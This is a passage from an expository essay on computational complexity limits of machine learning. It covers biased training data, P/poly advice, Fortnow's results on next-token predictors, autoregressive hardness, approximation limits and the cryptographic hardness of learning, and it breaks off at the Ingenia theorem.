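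A problem that is easier in this sense can still be hard. One example is deciding whether a number N has a prime factor smaller than k. The full list of N's prime factors certifies either answer, and a generator can quickly produce labelled examples by multiplying random primes. But a fast method for answering this question could also be used to factor large numbers quickly. A fast generator can therefore produce examples that no known method can solve quickly, even though it cannot represent an NP-hard problem in full.

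The theorem also doesn't estimate how many instances a generator misses, or how often they would come up in practice. In a supplement, Yehuda and colleagues construct an NP-hard problem for which the probability that any given polynomial-time generator prints a "yes" instance tends to zero as the strings get longer. They build the problem from strings that a mixture of such generators almost never prints, so the result is weak evidence about routing or timetabling.

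The theorem does not cover two kinds of generator. The first sometimes prints a wrong label, so rerunning it does not prove that a label is correct. The second calls a slow solver and may take exponential time, in which case rerunning it is not a quick check. Researchers do label training sets with slow solvers, but this limits them to small or moderately sized sets, which they are tempted to extend.

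### An accuracy of 94.2 per cent

Yehuda and colleagues tested such stretching on a problem about database queries. Each query is a list of conditions that must all hold. Query q covers query p if, in every possible database, each answer to p is also an answer to q. For example, "people who acted in some film" covers "people who directed a film they acted in". Deciding whether one query covers another is NP-complete.

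They drew pairs of queries from the region where "yes" and "no" are about equally common, and labelled them with Vampire, an automatic theorem prover. They then enlarged the set a hundredfold with rewrites that cannot change the answer. If q covers p, it still does after one adds a condition to p, which makes p stricter, or deletes one from q, which makes q looser. If q does not cover p, one can add conditions to q instead. Other rewrites merge two variables, split one into two, or shuffle the order of the conditions.

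The model was an LSTM, a type of neural network that reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of what came before. According to the conference slides of Yehuda and colleagues, it reached 94.2% accuracy on test data generated the same way as the training data. On the complete set of 537,477,120 pairs of small queries, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, while a program that always answered "no" would have scored more than 90%.

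The hardest test used pairs where p had ten conditions and q had eight. Yehuda and colleagues adjusted the number of variables so that q covered p about half the time. They generated the "yes" and "no" pairs by the same process, so that superficial features would reveal little about the answer. The model got 64.7% of these pairs right, while random guessing would get about 50%.

The rewrites probably explain part of the fall. In "yes" pairs they tend to make p longer and q shorter, and in "no" pairs they can lengthen q but never p. A network can therefore gain accuracy by comparing lengths, but this comparison doesn't help when p always has ten conditions and q always has eight.

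The experiment shows that a high score on held-out data can come from how someone made the data, even when every label is correct. It doesn't test the theorem directly, because the original labels came from a slow prover, which the theorem doesn't cover, and accuracy can drop on unfamiliar data even when the problems are easy. The experiment also used only one, fairly simple network.

### What people write down

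People also write questions by starting from the answers. A teacher who wants a quadratic equation with whole-number solutions picks 3 and 5 and writes x² − 8x + 15 = 0. When people don't choose their questions, as registrars and dispatchers don't, they have limited time and mostly record what they managed to solve.

The resulting bias can be strong. Suppose that an office receives 1,000 timetabling requests, of which 900 are easy and 100 are hard. It solves all the easy ones and 5 of the hard ones, and it files only the 905 solved cases. A model that solves every easy request and no hard ones scores 99.4% on this file but only 90% on the requests as they arrive. Testing the model on filed cases that were kept out of its training would not reveal the difference, because those cases went through the same selection.

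People nevertheless differ from the generators in the theorem. Their work includes the results of very long searches, such as the shortest tour of 85,900 cities or theorems that took mathematicians centuries to prove. An author who spends ten years on one answer is not a fast generator in any useful sense. People also make mistakes, whereas the theorem requires every label to be right. The theorem concerns generators that work at every input length, but the human record is finite. Nobody has a mathematical description of the process that produced it.

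A weaker version of the argument still applies to answers that people justify in writing. A proof of impossibility that others can check is a certificate, so the record will not contain justified claims of impossibility whose shortest proofs are too long for a person to write or a computer to store. But a short proof may be extremely hard to find, so the record can still contain many difficult instances.

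The argument that human records are biased towards solvable instances thus depends on ordinary facts about time and publishing. The argument is strong, but the size of the bias is hard to measure because most failed attempts were never written down. The bias will also vary by field. A company that logs every delivery request, including those it handled badly, has a less selective record than a journal that prints only finished proofs, but many of the routes in its log will be longer than necessary.

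Imitating such a record does not require solving the worst case. A model only needs to answer the kinds of questions people recorded with the kinds of answers they gave, and the record contains no answers to instances that nobody could solve. Imitation can still be hard. Someone can multiply two large primes and quickly write down the product followed by the primes, but a model given only the product must factor it to continue the line.

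Success on the record also does not show that a model has solved the worst case. Statistical guarantees hold only on average and only near the training data, as *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) also stresses. For hard problems, selection makes this limit harder to notice because it disproportionately leaves difficult instances out of the record. A better test would take requests as they arrive, before anyone knows whether they are solvable, and use a slow solver to label them. That test would still cover only one office's requests, and users may also ask for things beyond anything in the human record.

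### What measured examples can add

The record also gives a model information it could not compute in the time it has to answer. *Power of data in quantum machine learning* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one can prove how much the data help.

An experimenter prepares n qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, in a state described by a list x of p numbers, lets them evolve in a fixed way and measures some quantity. The average result is f(x). A general state of n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers to describe, so a direct simulation of 50 qubits would have to track about 10¹⁵ numbers.

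Huang and colleagues prove that if an ordinary computer could calculate f(x) efficiently for every such evolution and measurement without training data, BPP would equal BQP. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer with random bits can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error, and BQP is the corresponding class for quantum computers. Most researchers believe BQP is larger.

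Yet the function has a simple form. For real numbers x₁ to x_p, it is

f(x) = Σₖ Σₗ Bₖₗ xₖ xₗ,

where k and l each run from 1 to p. The p² coefficients Bₖₗ contain everything about the evolution and the measurement, and they are the same for every x. Calculating them from the laws of physics may require simulating the whole system, but a learner can estimate them from examples.

When p = 2, f(x) = B₁₁x₁² + 2B₁₂x₁x₂ + B₂₂x₂², so three exact measurements are enough. Suppose the experimenter measures 0.2 for the state (1, 0), which is B₁₁, and 0.6 for the state (0, 1), which is B₂₂. For the state (1/√2, 1/√2), the formula gives 0.4, the average of B₁₁ and B₂₂, plus B₁₂. If the measured value is 0.7, B₁₂ must be 0.3. The learner can now predict that the state (0.6, 0.8) will give 0.744, without simulating anything.

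For general p, Huang and colleagues show that a particular learning method trained on N examples has an average error of at most

c × √(p²/N),

where c is a constant. An average error of ε therefore takes a number of examples proportional to p²/ε², and halving the error takes four times as many.

The two computers are not doing quite the same task. The program without data must handle any evolution described to it, while the learner gets fresh measurements for each one. The quantum system that produced those measurements has in effect already done the hard part of the calculation. The learner's guarantee also covers only the average error over the distribution of x, not the error for every x.

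Huang and colleagues consider this case simple because it needs only about as many training examples as the function has coefficients. For richer models, they replace p² with a number that is smaller the better the learner's similarity measure fits the function. When this number is small compared with N, an ordinary computer can predict the function accurately even if the function is hard to compute for any single input. They also constructed data sets, with up to 30 qubits, on which a quantum method predicted clearly better than the ordinary methods they tried. In other cases, data narrowed the gap between the two kinds of computer.

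The example works because every input shares the same coefficients. Factoring has no known equivalent, and a file of a million factored numbers does little to help factor a new one, because the new number has primes of its own. Human records fall between these extremes. A theorem that took decades to prove can be cited in a single line of later proofs, so storing it saves work on many new problems, but the shortest tour of Britain's pubs does little to help plan one of Spain's. How much a record of past searches helps with a new hard instance depends on what that instance shares with the old ones, and complexity theory has no general way to calculate this.

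### Weights as advice

Complexity theorists have a formal model for stored results. A yes-or-no problem L is in the class P/poly if there is a polynomial-time algorithm A and, for each input length n, a string αₙ of polynomial length such that

A(x, αₙ) = L(x) for every x of length n.

The string αₙ is the advice. *Exponential quantum advantages in learning quantum observables from classical data* (2024) gives an equivalent definition: P/poly contains the problems that a family of polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length. According to *Provable learning separation for predicting time-evolution of quantum many-body systems* (2026), advice suits the analysis of machine learning because it represents a first stage that takes a lot of computation, followed by a second that takes less. Similarly, someone spends years calculating a printed table of logarithms,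 and its users can then multiply large numbers by looking up two entries and adding them.

Fortnow compares a model's weights to advice, and their sizes also roughly match. He estimates that current frontier models have about a trillion weights and accept at most about a million tokens of input. A trillion is a million squared, so the weights are about as long as polynomial advice could be, although he warns that such comparisons need care when the input length is fixed. He also describes the weights as a lossy compression of the training data. Unlike a table, they may contain general methods as well as stored results, and he notes that further training changes how the model computes.

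The definition of P/poly doesn't restrict where the advice comes from, so, as *Shadows of quantum machine learning* (2023) points out, the class includes even problems that no computer can solve. For example, let the answer for every input of length n be "yes" if the nth computer program eventually stops, and "no" otherwise. No algorithm can work this out for all n, but one bit of advice per length gives the answer. One labelled example per length would also give it, if somebody could supply the label.

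Training examples are a more limited kind of advice. In the usual definition, the learner receives a polynomial number of inputs drawn from a distribution, with their correct answers, and must then answer every input of the same length correctly with probability at least 2/3. Huang and colleagues show that every problem such a learner can solve is in P/poly. The learner can repeat the process with new examples and take a majority vote until its chance of error on each input of length n is below 1/2ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, so a random collection of examples and random bits fails on fewer than one of them on average. Some collection therefore fails on none, and it can serve as the advice.

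*On classical advice, sampling advice and complexity assumptions for learning separations* (2024) proves that learning from samples is strictly weaker than arbitrary advice. To see why, suppose one string of each length has the answer "yes", and these strings follow no pattern that a fast program could find. Advice can contain the string, but a learner whose examples come from a fast generator will almost certainly see only the answer "no".

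These results can also be used to prove that some learning tasks remain hard however the learner uses its data. If some problem in BQP is outside P/poly, as most researchers believe, no polynomial amount of stored information, including training examples, lets an ordinary computer solve it quickly on every input. *Exponential quantum advantages in learning quantum observables from classical data* and *Provable learning separation for predicting time-evolution of quantum many-body systems* use this assumption to construct tasks that a quantum computer can learn and an ordinary one cannot. *Exponential separations between classical and quantum learners* (2023) describes a version of P/poly closer to actual machine learning, in which the algorithm may err on a fraction ε of the inputs and the stored information may grow as ε shrinks.

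Advice of polynomial length exists for 3-SAT exactly if NP is contained in P/poly. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level, which most theorists consider unlikely. But nobody can rule out that P/poly contains NP, and Fortnow notes that nobody can even rule out that it contains all problems solvable in nondeterministic exponential time, a far larger class than NP.

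Even if such advice exists, a model would still have to acquire it. Fortnow observes that learning is typically uniform, meaning that one ordinary algorithm works for every input length. Any information in the weights that is not in the data must therefore come from the computation this algorithm performs during training.

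## Approximating a distribution and approximating an answer

People who doubt that hardness results limit AI often reply that a system only needs to approximate. They may mean that its answers only need to be close to optimal, as when Gwern points out that people settle for near-optimal solutions. Or they may mean that a model trained on human work only needs to imitate what people write.

A system can approximate a distribution well without approximating the best answer well, and vice versa. Suppose a delivery firm trains a model on logs of its dispatchers' routes, which are typically 10% longer than the shortest ones. A model that imitates the dispatchers perfectly matches the data distribution, but its routes are also typically 10% too long. A solver that always finds the shortest route gives better answers, but it is a poor model of the logs because it assigns zero probability to most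 of the routes the dispatchers chose.

### Near-optimal answers

*Some optimal inapproximability results* (Håstad, 2002) uses the standard definition for maximisation problems, in which a method is a C-approximation if its answer on every instance is worth at least 1/C of the best possible value. The answer need not be optimal, but the guarantee is still worst-case because it must hold for every instance.

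The optimisation version of 3-SAT asks for an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. If every clause has exactly three variables, a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. A program can guarantee at least that share by fixing the variables one at a time, each time choosing the value that gives the higher average if all later variables are random. Suppose a formula has 800 clauses, so the average starts at 700, and the variable A appears in 30 clauses and "not A" in 20. Setting A true satisfies the 30 clauses, which adds 30 × 1/8 = 3.75 to the average. The other 20 clauses now depend on two variables, so their chance of being satisfied drops from 7/8 to 3/4, which subtracts 20 × 1/8 = 2.5. The average rises to 701.25. Every variable has at least one value that keeps the average from falling, so the finished assignment satisfies at least 700 clauses.

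Guessing satisfies 87.5% of the clauses on average, and Håstad proved that no polynomial-time method can guarantee noticeably more unless P = NP. For any ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of them. The limit therefore holds even for satisfiable formulas, as *Approximating Satisfiable Satisfiability Problems* also notes. For example, a polynomial-time method that satisfied 88.5% of the clauses of every satisfiable formula would imply P = NP. By Håstad's account, the best earlier result had ruled out only guarantees above 96.25%.

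To prove this, Håstad starts from probabilistically checkable proofs, which are written so that a checker can test them by reading a few randomly chosen bits. A correct proof passes the checks, but any supposed proof of a false statement fails many of them. If the bits of the proof become variables and the checks become clauses, a false statement produces a formula in which every assignment leaves a sizeable share of the clauses false. An ordinary translation from one hard problem to another would not be enough, because it might turn an unsatisfiable formula into one where some assignment satisfies all but one clause.

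Håstad proved a hardness result for linear equations that each state whether the sum of three unknown bits is odd or even. If all the equations can hold at once, Gaussian elimination finds a solution quickly. But if only 99% of them can, it is NP-hard to guarantee a solution that satisfies noticeably more than half, the fraction that random guessing satisfies on average.

Other problems are easier to approximate. For knapsack, a fast method can guarantee 99% of the best value, or any other fixed share below 100%. Whether near-optimal answers are easier to find than optimal ones therefore depends on the problem. Håstad's theorem also concerns formulas that, like Kun's Super Mario levels, were built for a proof, so it is no evidence that a scheduler's formulas are hard to approximate. It does give a useful baseline, since a system that satisfies 87% of the clauses in such formulas has done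 no better than chance.

### Approximation in models of the mind

Cognitive scientists have had a similar argument about people. Many of their models assume that the mind performs Bayesian inference, which means working out how probable each explanation is given the evidence. Doing this exactly is NP-hard in general, and defenders of the models reply that the mind approximates it. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij) argues that approximation alone does not make the problem tractable.

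Their main example is the search for the most probable explanation. The input is a set of observations, a set of hypotheses that may each be true or false, and a network that describes how the observations and hypotheses depend on one another. The output is the combination of true and false hypotheses that is most probable given the observations. A doctor considering 20 possible conditions would have 2²⁰ combinations to compare, or about a million.

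Finding the most probable combination is NP-hard. Kwisthout and colleagues cite proofs that it is also NP-hard to find a combination whose probability is close to the highest, or one whose probability is at least q, for any q strictly between 0 and 1. Lowering the required probability from 90% to 1% therefore doesn't make the general problem tractable.

This seems to conflict with modellers' experience that approximate algorithms often run fast and perform well. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that such algorithms do well only on a restricted set of inputs, for which the problem is tractable, and they recommend stating the restriction. One restriction that makes the problem tractable is bounded tree-width, which roughly means that the network resembles a tree. Suppose that the doctor's 20 conditions form a chain, in which each depends directly only on the one before, and that each symptom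 depends on one condition. A program can then move along the chain, keeping at each step only the best partial explanation in which the current condition is present and the best in which it is absent. It finds the exact answer in about 80 calculations instead of a million.

Kwisthout and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no fast system can give near-optimal answers to every possible input for Bayesian inference in general. A model can still have a low average loss on data from D, because D makes some inputs more likely than others. But they also demand a stated restriction on the inputs, which is hard to give for a language model because nobody can describe the distribution of human text well enough to say which networks or formulas it covers.

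Part of the disagreement is about what "approximation" means. Kwisthout (2015) notes that when computer scientists call an algorithm an approximation, they typically mean that the value of its output is within some bound of the optimum. In *Approximating Bayes?*, Levy (2025) considers three interpretations of the claim that the mind approximates one computation by carrying out another, and finds problems with each.

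### How far a model is from the data

A claim that a model's distribution μ is close to the data distribution D needs a measure of closeness. The expected loss that training lowers is also known as the cross-entropy:

H(D, μ) = −Σ D(x) log₂ μ(x),

where the sum runs over all possible texts x. Its excess over the entropy H(D) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only if μ = D:

KL(D‖μ) = Σ D(x) log₂ (D(x)/μ(x)).

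Suppose a dispatcher picks route 1 half the time and routes 2 and 3 a quarter of the time each, while a model gives them probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The model's losses on the routes are 2, 2 and 1 bits, so its expected loss is 1.75 bits. The entropy is 1.5 bits and the divergence is 0.25 bits. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) describes the divergence as the extra bits needed to compress data with a code designed for the wrong distribution. Someone who stored a long log of the dispatcher's choices with a code built from the model would need about a quarter of a bit more per delivery than necessary.

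A small divergence does limit how much worse a model's answers can be than those in its data. Pinsker's inequality, which Fortnow uses, implies that the probability of any event differs between D and μ by at most √(KL/2). If the divergence is 0.02 bits, the difference is at most 0.1, so if 95% of the answers in the data are right, at least 85% of the answers in texts drawn from the model are right too. This guarantee is an average over D, and it depends on how often the people who wrote the data were right.

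A larger divergence can still look small when a model fails seriously. Suppose a model imitates the data perfectly half the time and produces nonsense the other half. It gives every real text at least half the correct probability, so its divergence is at most one bit, tiny compared with the thousands of bits in a long document. The reverse error, giving probability zero to a text that does occur, makes the divergence infinite.

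### What a next-token predictor can represent

Fortnow's April 2026 account begins with the kind of distribution that a language model can represent. Such a model calculates the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far. If it can always do this in polynomial time, its distribution over whole texts is computable, meaning that a fast program can calculate the total probability of any string x and all strings before it in alphabetical order.

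Three-bit strings are enough to show how the proof works. The strings up to 101 are those that begin with 0, the string 100, and 101 itself. The model's first prediction gives the probability that a string begins with 0. The probability of 100 is the product of the predicted probabilities that the first bit is 1, that 0 follows 1, and that 0 follows 10. The probability of 101 is a similar product, and adding the three numbers gives the cumulative probability. For a string of n bits, the sum has at most n + 1 terms.

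Conversely, next-token probabilities can be computed from cumulative probabilities. Strings with the same opening are consecutive in alphabetical order, so subtracting two cumulative probabilities gives the probability of that opening. Dividing the probability of the opening 10 by that of the opening 1 gives the probability that 0 follows 1. Next-token predictors and computable distributions are therefore equivalent, even when the program has advice in the form of trained weights.

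A distribution is sampleable if a fast program can produce examples from it. If one-way functions exist, some sampleable distributions are not computable. Fortnow's example is a program that picks a random x, calculates y = f(x) for a one-way function f, and prints y followed by x. If a fast predictor had the right probabilities for these texts, anyone could give it y and recover x one bit at a time, which would invert f.

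The processes that produce real data may resemble this program, because a finished text can leave out the steps that led to it. Fortnow expects the data to come from distributions that are sampleable or more complex. A next-token predictor can represent only computable distributions, so it must substitute one of those.

### Chance in place of computation

Fortnow's main theorem gives the best substitute in an extreme case. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string of n bits. No fast program, even one given advice, can distinguish the output from truly random bits. Cryptographers can build such a generator from any one-way function. Let D be the distribution of the generator's outputs and U the uniform distribution, which gives every n-bit string the same probability.

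D and U are far apart as distributions. With a 128-bit seed and a 1,000-bit output, the generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. If different seeds give different outputs, D has 128 bits of entropy. A model that predicts every bit with probability 1/2 has a loss of 1,000 bits, so KL(D‖U) is 872 bits.

Suppose now that a model μ meets three conditions:

- It is computable, possibly with advice.
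- It gives every n-bit string a probability of at least 2 to the power −nᵏ, for some fixed k.
- It fits D at least as well as the uniform distribution does, so that KL(D‖μ) ≤ KL(D‖U).

Fortnow proves that KL(U‖μ) is then negligible, meaning it eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every c. The uniform distribution is computable, so the best computable model of D always meets the third condition. The ideal next-token predictor learns almost the same distribution as it would from coin tosses alone, however long it trains on the generator's output.

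The proof compares the two models on each string x. Let

g(x) = log₂(1/μ(x)) − n,

the number of bits by which μ's loss on x exceeds the uniform model's. Averaged over D, g equals KL(D‖μ) − KL(D‖U), which is at most zero by assumption. Averaged over U, it equals KL(U‖μ), which is never negative. Because μ is computable, a fast program can calculate g. If the two averages differed noticeably, the program could use g to tell the generator's output from random bits, which is impossible. The averages must therefore be nearly equal, and since one is at most zero and the other at least zero, both must be nearly zero.

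Neural networks satisfy the condition on minimum probabilities because their last step, called softmax, gives every token a probability above zero. Without that condition, Fortnow can still show that μ is statistically close to uniform.

The generator's code and the seed together give a short description of each output, but finding the seed would take too long. The model therefore uses probabilities to represent what it cannot compute. Fortnow compares this with Laplace's eighteenth-century remark that people use probability to make up for their ignorance of causes.

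The same thing can happen with ordinary hard questions. A collection of text might consist of random 3-SAT formulas with 1,000 variables near the threshold, each followed by the correct verdict, with "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" equally common. A model that cannot decide the formulas does best to give each verdict a probability of 1/2, which adds one bit per formula to its loss. The formula itself takes about 130,000 bits to write out, so complete failure on the verdict, the only hard part of the text, increases the loss by less than a thousandth of a per cent.

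Fortnow suggests that this tolerance for uncertainty is a source of strength, because a model that is allowed to answer with probabilities can represent systems too complex for it to calculate. The theorem supports part of this suggestion by showing that falling back on chance is optimal when the structure of the data is completely hidden, as it is by design in pseudorandom strings. Much of the structure in human text is visible, though some is hidden, and the theorem provides no way to measure the proportions. Fortnow calls the paper a first step towards explaining Optiland.

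### The same pairs in two orders

The order of a text's contents can affect whether a model must treat part of the text as random. For example, the product of two large primes is quick to write down, but it is hard to write the factors after it. With this example, we can measure the effect in bits.

Suppose a program picks two random 1,000-bit primes, p < q, and multiplies them to get N. There are about 2¹⁹⁷⁸ such pairs, so each line of data contains about 1,978 bits of information.

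If the lines list p, q and then N, a fast model can come close to the minimum loss. It can predict the bits of the primes from the known density of primes and quick primality tests, then multiply p and q to predict N with no additional loss.

If the lines list N first, the entropy is still 1,978 bits, because the lines contain the same triples. A model with unlimited computing power would have a loss of 1,978 bits on N and none on the factors, since N determines them. A model that cannot factor N has to treat at least the leading bits of p as random. A method Don Coppersmith published in 1996 quickly recovers the rest of p from N and about half of p's bits, and division then gives q. The model still has a loss of about 500 bits on the leading bits of p, and no published method for ordinary computers removes it in reasonable time.

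A model with nearly perfect loss on lines that list the factors before their product N has therefore learned to multiply, but its loss doesn't show whether it can factor. Collecting more such lines or making the model larger doesn't change this. The way to test factoring is to give the model N and check whether it outputs the factors.

Even fluent text in the harder order, with N before its factors, would not prove that a model can factor. A model with private working space could choose p and q there, multiply them, and then print N followed by its factors. It could produce a long series of correctly factored numbers this way, but the method fails if a user supplies N. People who ask a model questions need it to continue a given opening, which is a different task from producing its own examples.

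Mazor and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They take a pseudorandom generator g that turns n random bits into 2n bits, and consider texts made of g(x) followed by x. The entropy is n bits, and a program can compress every text to n bits by storing only x and recalculating g(x). Yet if one-way functions exist, every efficient next-token predictor has an excess loss of at least (1 − ε)n bits, for any fixed ε > 0 and all large enough n. If x comes first instead, an efficient predictor can avoid any excess loss by treating x as random and then calculating g(x).

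Prediction corresponds to monotone compression, in which the compressed texts keep the alphabetical order of the originals. Mazor and colleagues show that an efficient predictor yields an efficient monotone compressor that is worse by at most two bits per text, and that a monotone compressor yields a predictor with no additional loss. Storing x in place of g(x) and x scrambles the alphabetical order, so it doesn't yield a good predictor. Conversely, they prove that if one-way functions did not exist, even in a slightly weakened sense, any efficient compressor for a sampleable distribution would yield a predictor that is approximately as good. The large penalty for putting the answer last thus depends on the same assumption as cryptography.

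### Strings that are easy to check and hard to continue

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) reaches a related conclusion from NP-hardness. An autoregressive model predicts each symbol from the symbols before it. The paper considers texts that consist of a formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it. A fast program can check whether a text is valid and calculate its relative weight, which falls by a factor of three with each additional symbol.

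The difficulty arises where the formula ends and the assignment begins. The probability that the next bit is 1 is above zero exactly when some satisfying assignment makes the first variable true. To test whether any formula F is satisfiable, one can add a new first variable, Z, and write a formula that is true if either every variable, including Z, is false, or Z is true and F is satisfied. The new formula always has a satisfying assignment, so it occurs as an opening. The predicted probability that Z is true is above zero exactly when F is satisfiable.

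A fast predictor with the right probabilities would therefore solve every 3-SAT formula. Lin and colleagues allow its parameters to come from any source and to grow polynomially with the length of the text, which makes them a form of advice. If NP is not contained in P/poly, no such predictor exists, however much data and computation are used to train it. Under the same assumption, a fast predictor cannot even approximate the probabilities to within a constant factor, and if it gives every valid text nonzero probability, it must rank some invalid text at least as high as a valid one.

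These worst-case results imply that every compact model gets some openings wrong, but they don't show that such openings are common or that the errors noticeably raise the expected loss. In this distribution the errors may hardly matter, because long texts have so little weight. Mazor and colleagues prove a large average loss, which is more informative about training, but they need the stronger assumption that one-way functions exist. Lin and colleagues say they don't know whether most problems in P share the limitation, and they connect this to open questions about average-case hardness.

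*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) applies a similar argument to filtering. Suppose a model writes a formula and then a random assignment, and a filter keeps only the texts in which the assignment satisfies the formula. Both are fast, but the remaining texts are of the kind Lin and colleagues studied. The paper proves that, if P ≠ NP, there are a fast model and a fast filter for which no fast next-token predictor produces exactly the texts that pass.

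Even a model with exactly the right distribution may be unable to find its most probable text. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) distinguishes calculating next-token probabilities, which can be easy, from finding the most probable complete text, which can be hard. Suppose a model reads a formula with n variables and writes n random bits, one for each variable. If the bits satisfy the formula, it stops. Otherwise it adds one more random bit and then stops. Every next-token probability is easy to calculate. But a text with a satisfying assignment has probability 1/2ⁿ and any other text has half that, so finding the most probable text means finding a satisfying assignment if there is one, which can be hard.

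Lin and colleagues describe three ways around their own limit, each with a cost:

| Type of model | What it gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-based model, which scores whole texts | It can represent every text that passes a fast test | Fast generation of texts |
| Model with hidden text before the visible text | It can produce exactly the "yes" instances of any problem in NP | Fast calculation of a text's probability |
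| Lookup table | It can represent any distribution up to a given length | Compact size |

They also tested a mixed design that multiplies a language model's probability for a text by a learned correction for the whole text. It improved predictions slightly but consistently for two types of network on three collections of ordinary text. So scoring whole texts can help in practice, although none of the collections was built to contain hard problems.

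Models that write a chain of thought resemble those with hidden text. Fortnow's equivalence applies to the reasoning and the answer together, but the probability of the answer alone is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, and that sum may be hard to calculate. Hidden text also adds this power only if it comes first. For example, a model can choose an assignment, keep it hidden, and write a formula that it satisfies, as the simple generator of satisfiable formulas does, but it still can't solve a formula that somebody else provides, for the same reason that private working space doesn't help with a user's N.

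### A cipher whose key the weights could hold

Fortnow's theorem describes the best computable model, but he warns that efficient training cannot always find it. His example uses a cipher such as AES, a standard encryption method. With a fixed secret key k, the cipher turns each 128-bit block x into another block y = f_k(x), and anyone with the key can turn y back into x. The training data are pairs (y, x), all made with the same key.

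A model whose weights contain the key can predict these pairs with the minimum possible loss, which is 128 bits. Every y is equally likely, so the model gives each bit of y a probability of 1/2 and loses 128 bits. It then decrypts y and predicts x with no further loss. A model without the key has to give each bit of x a probability of 1/2 too, so its total loss is 256 bits.

These data have an excellent computable model, unlike the output of a pseudorandom generator with a fresh seed each time. A key of 128 or 256 bits would take up almost no space in the weights and would help with every new pair. But to find that model, a training method would have to work out the secret key from examples of encrypted and decrypted text, which AES is designed to prevent. A handful of pairs almost certainly determines the key already, so more data would not remove the obstacle, which is the amount of computation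 needed to find the key.

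## Whether training can find a good model

Other small circuits raise the same problem as the cipher. In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant considered a learner that sees examples labelled by an unknown small circuit and has to predict new labels slightly better than guessing. They proved that any learner that could do this quickly for every small circuit could be used to break RSA.

### Learning circuits would break codes

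In RSA, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. The key holder publishes a number N, the product of two large primes, and an exponent e, but keeps another exponent d secret. To encrypt a number x, the sender calculates y, the remainder when xᵉ is divided by N. The key holder recovers x as the remainder when yᵈ is divided by N. With the toy values N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the message 5 is encrypted as 26, the remainder when 5³ = 125 is divided by 33. Dividing 26⁷ by 33 leaves a remainder of 5, the original message.

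An attacker can pick random messages, encrypt them with the public key and note whether each message was odd or even. The message 5 gives the pair (26, odd). The attacker can make as many of these labelled examples as desired without knowing d. A small circuit that contains d labels every y correctly, so a perfect model exists. But cryptographers have proved that if a learner could find any model that guessed "odd" or "even" slightly better than a coin toss, the attacker could use it to recover whole messages.

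Kearns and Valiant obtained such results even for circuits with only a few layers of simple threshold units, an elementary kind of neural network. These limits hold whatever form the learner's output takes and however many samples it has. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) contrasts limits of this type with tasks that are slow to learn from few samples but fast to learn from many.

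Xiao (2009) explains that learning is hard if one-way functions exist, and that if learning is hard, then P ≠ NP. The second statement holds because a program can quickly check whether a circuit fits the examples. If P were equal to NP, a program could also quickly find a small circuit that fits them, and Valiant's counting argument implies that this circuit would predict new labels well. Valiant had already asked in 1984 whether P ≠ NP is enough to make learning hard.

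### Parity

Gradient training can also fail on a function that another fast method learns easily. Suppose someone secretly chooses some positions in an n-bit string and labels each string "odd" or "even" by the number of ones in those positions. If the hidden positions are 1, 3 and 4, the string 10110 is odd because it has three ones there, and 11001 is odd because it has one.

Gaussian elimination solves this problem. Adding two strings position by position, without carrying, gives a third string whose label follows from the first two labels. For example, 10110 and 11001 add up to 01111. Both are labeled odd, and odd plus odd is even, which is correct because 01111 has two ones in the hidden positions. A program can combine examples this way to work out the label of a string with a single one, which reveals whether the position of that one is in the hidden set. For 100 positions, 110 random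 examples are almost certainly enough, and the calculation takes about a million steps.

Gradient training adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the average loss, so it relies on partial progress lowering the loss. With parity, partial progress doesn't lower it. A guess that gets 99 of 100 positions right still does no better than chance, agreeing with the labels on exactly half of all strings.

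In practice, the network gets the same gradient whichever positions are hidden. With a squared-error loss, the hidden set affects the gradient only through the correlation between the labels and the sensitivity of the network's output to each weight. Because the parity functions of the 2ⁿ possible hidden sets are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of these correlations, summed over all the sets, cannot exceed a fixed total. A typical correlation is therefore at most about 2^(−n/2) times the size of the sensitivity. For n = 100 that is about one part in 10¹⁵, while 32-bit arithmetic rounds numbers at about one part in 10⁷. Detecting such a small effect in an average over random examples would take about 2¹⁰⁰ examples. In 1993 Kearns proved a similar limit for all methods that use only approximate averages over the data.

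The calculation assumes that the hidden set is chosen at random from all the possibilities. If only three of 100 positions matter, there are just 161,700 candidates, and networks can learn the rule, though slowly. Errors in the labels make the problem harder for other methods too. If 10% are wrong, Gaussian elimination fails because each addition compounds the errors, and nobody knows a fast replacement.

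Parity becomes easy to learn if the examples include the intermediate steps. Suppose each example shows whether the running total is odd or even after each position. A one changes this if it is in a hidden position and has no effect anywhere else, so a few examples are enough to tell whether any given position is hidden. A model can therefore learn from worked solutions in some cases where it could not learn from the same questions with only the final answers.

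### The engineer's problem

People rarely decrypt RSA by hand or compute the parity of 50 hidden bits, so these results leave open whether ordinary human behaviour can be learned. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a proof of the "Ingenia theorem", which is meant to answer that question. The theorem is about an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to build human-like AI by machine learning under ideal conditions.

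The engineer can draw pairs (s, b) from a distribution D, where s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors or sampling bias. The engineer may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists.

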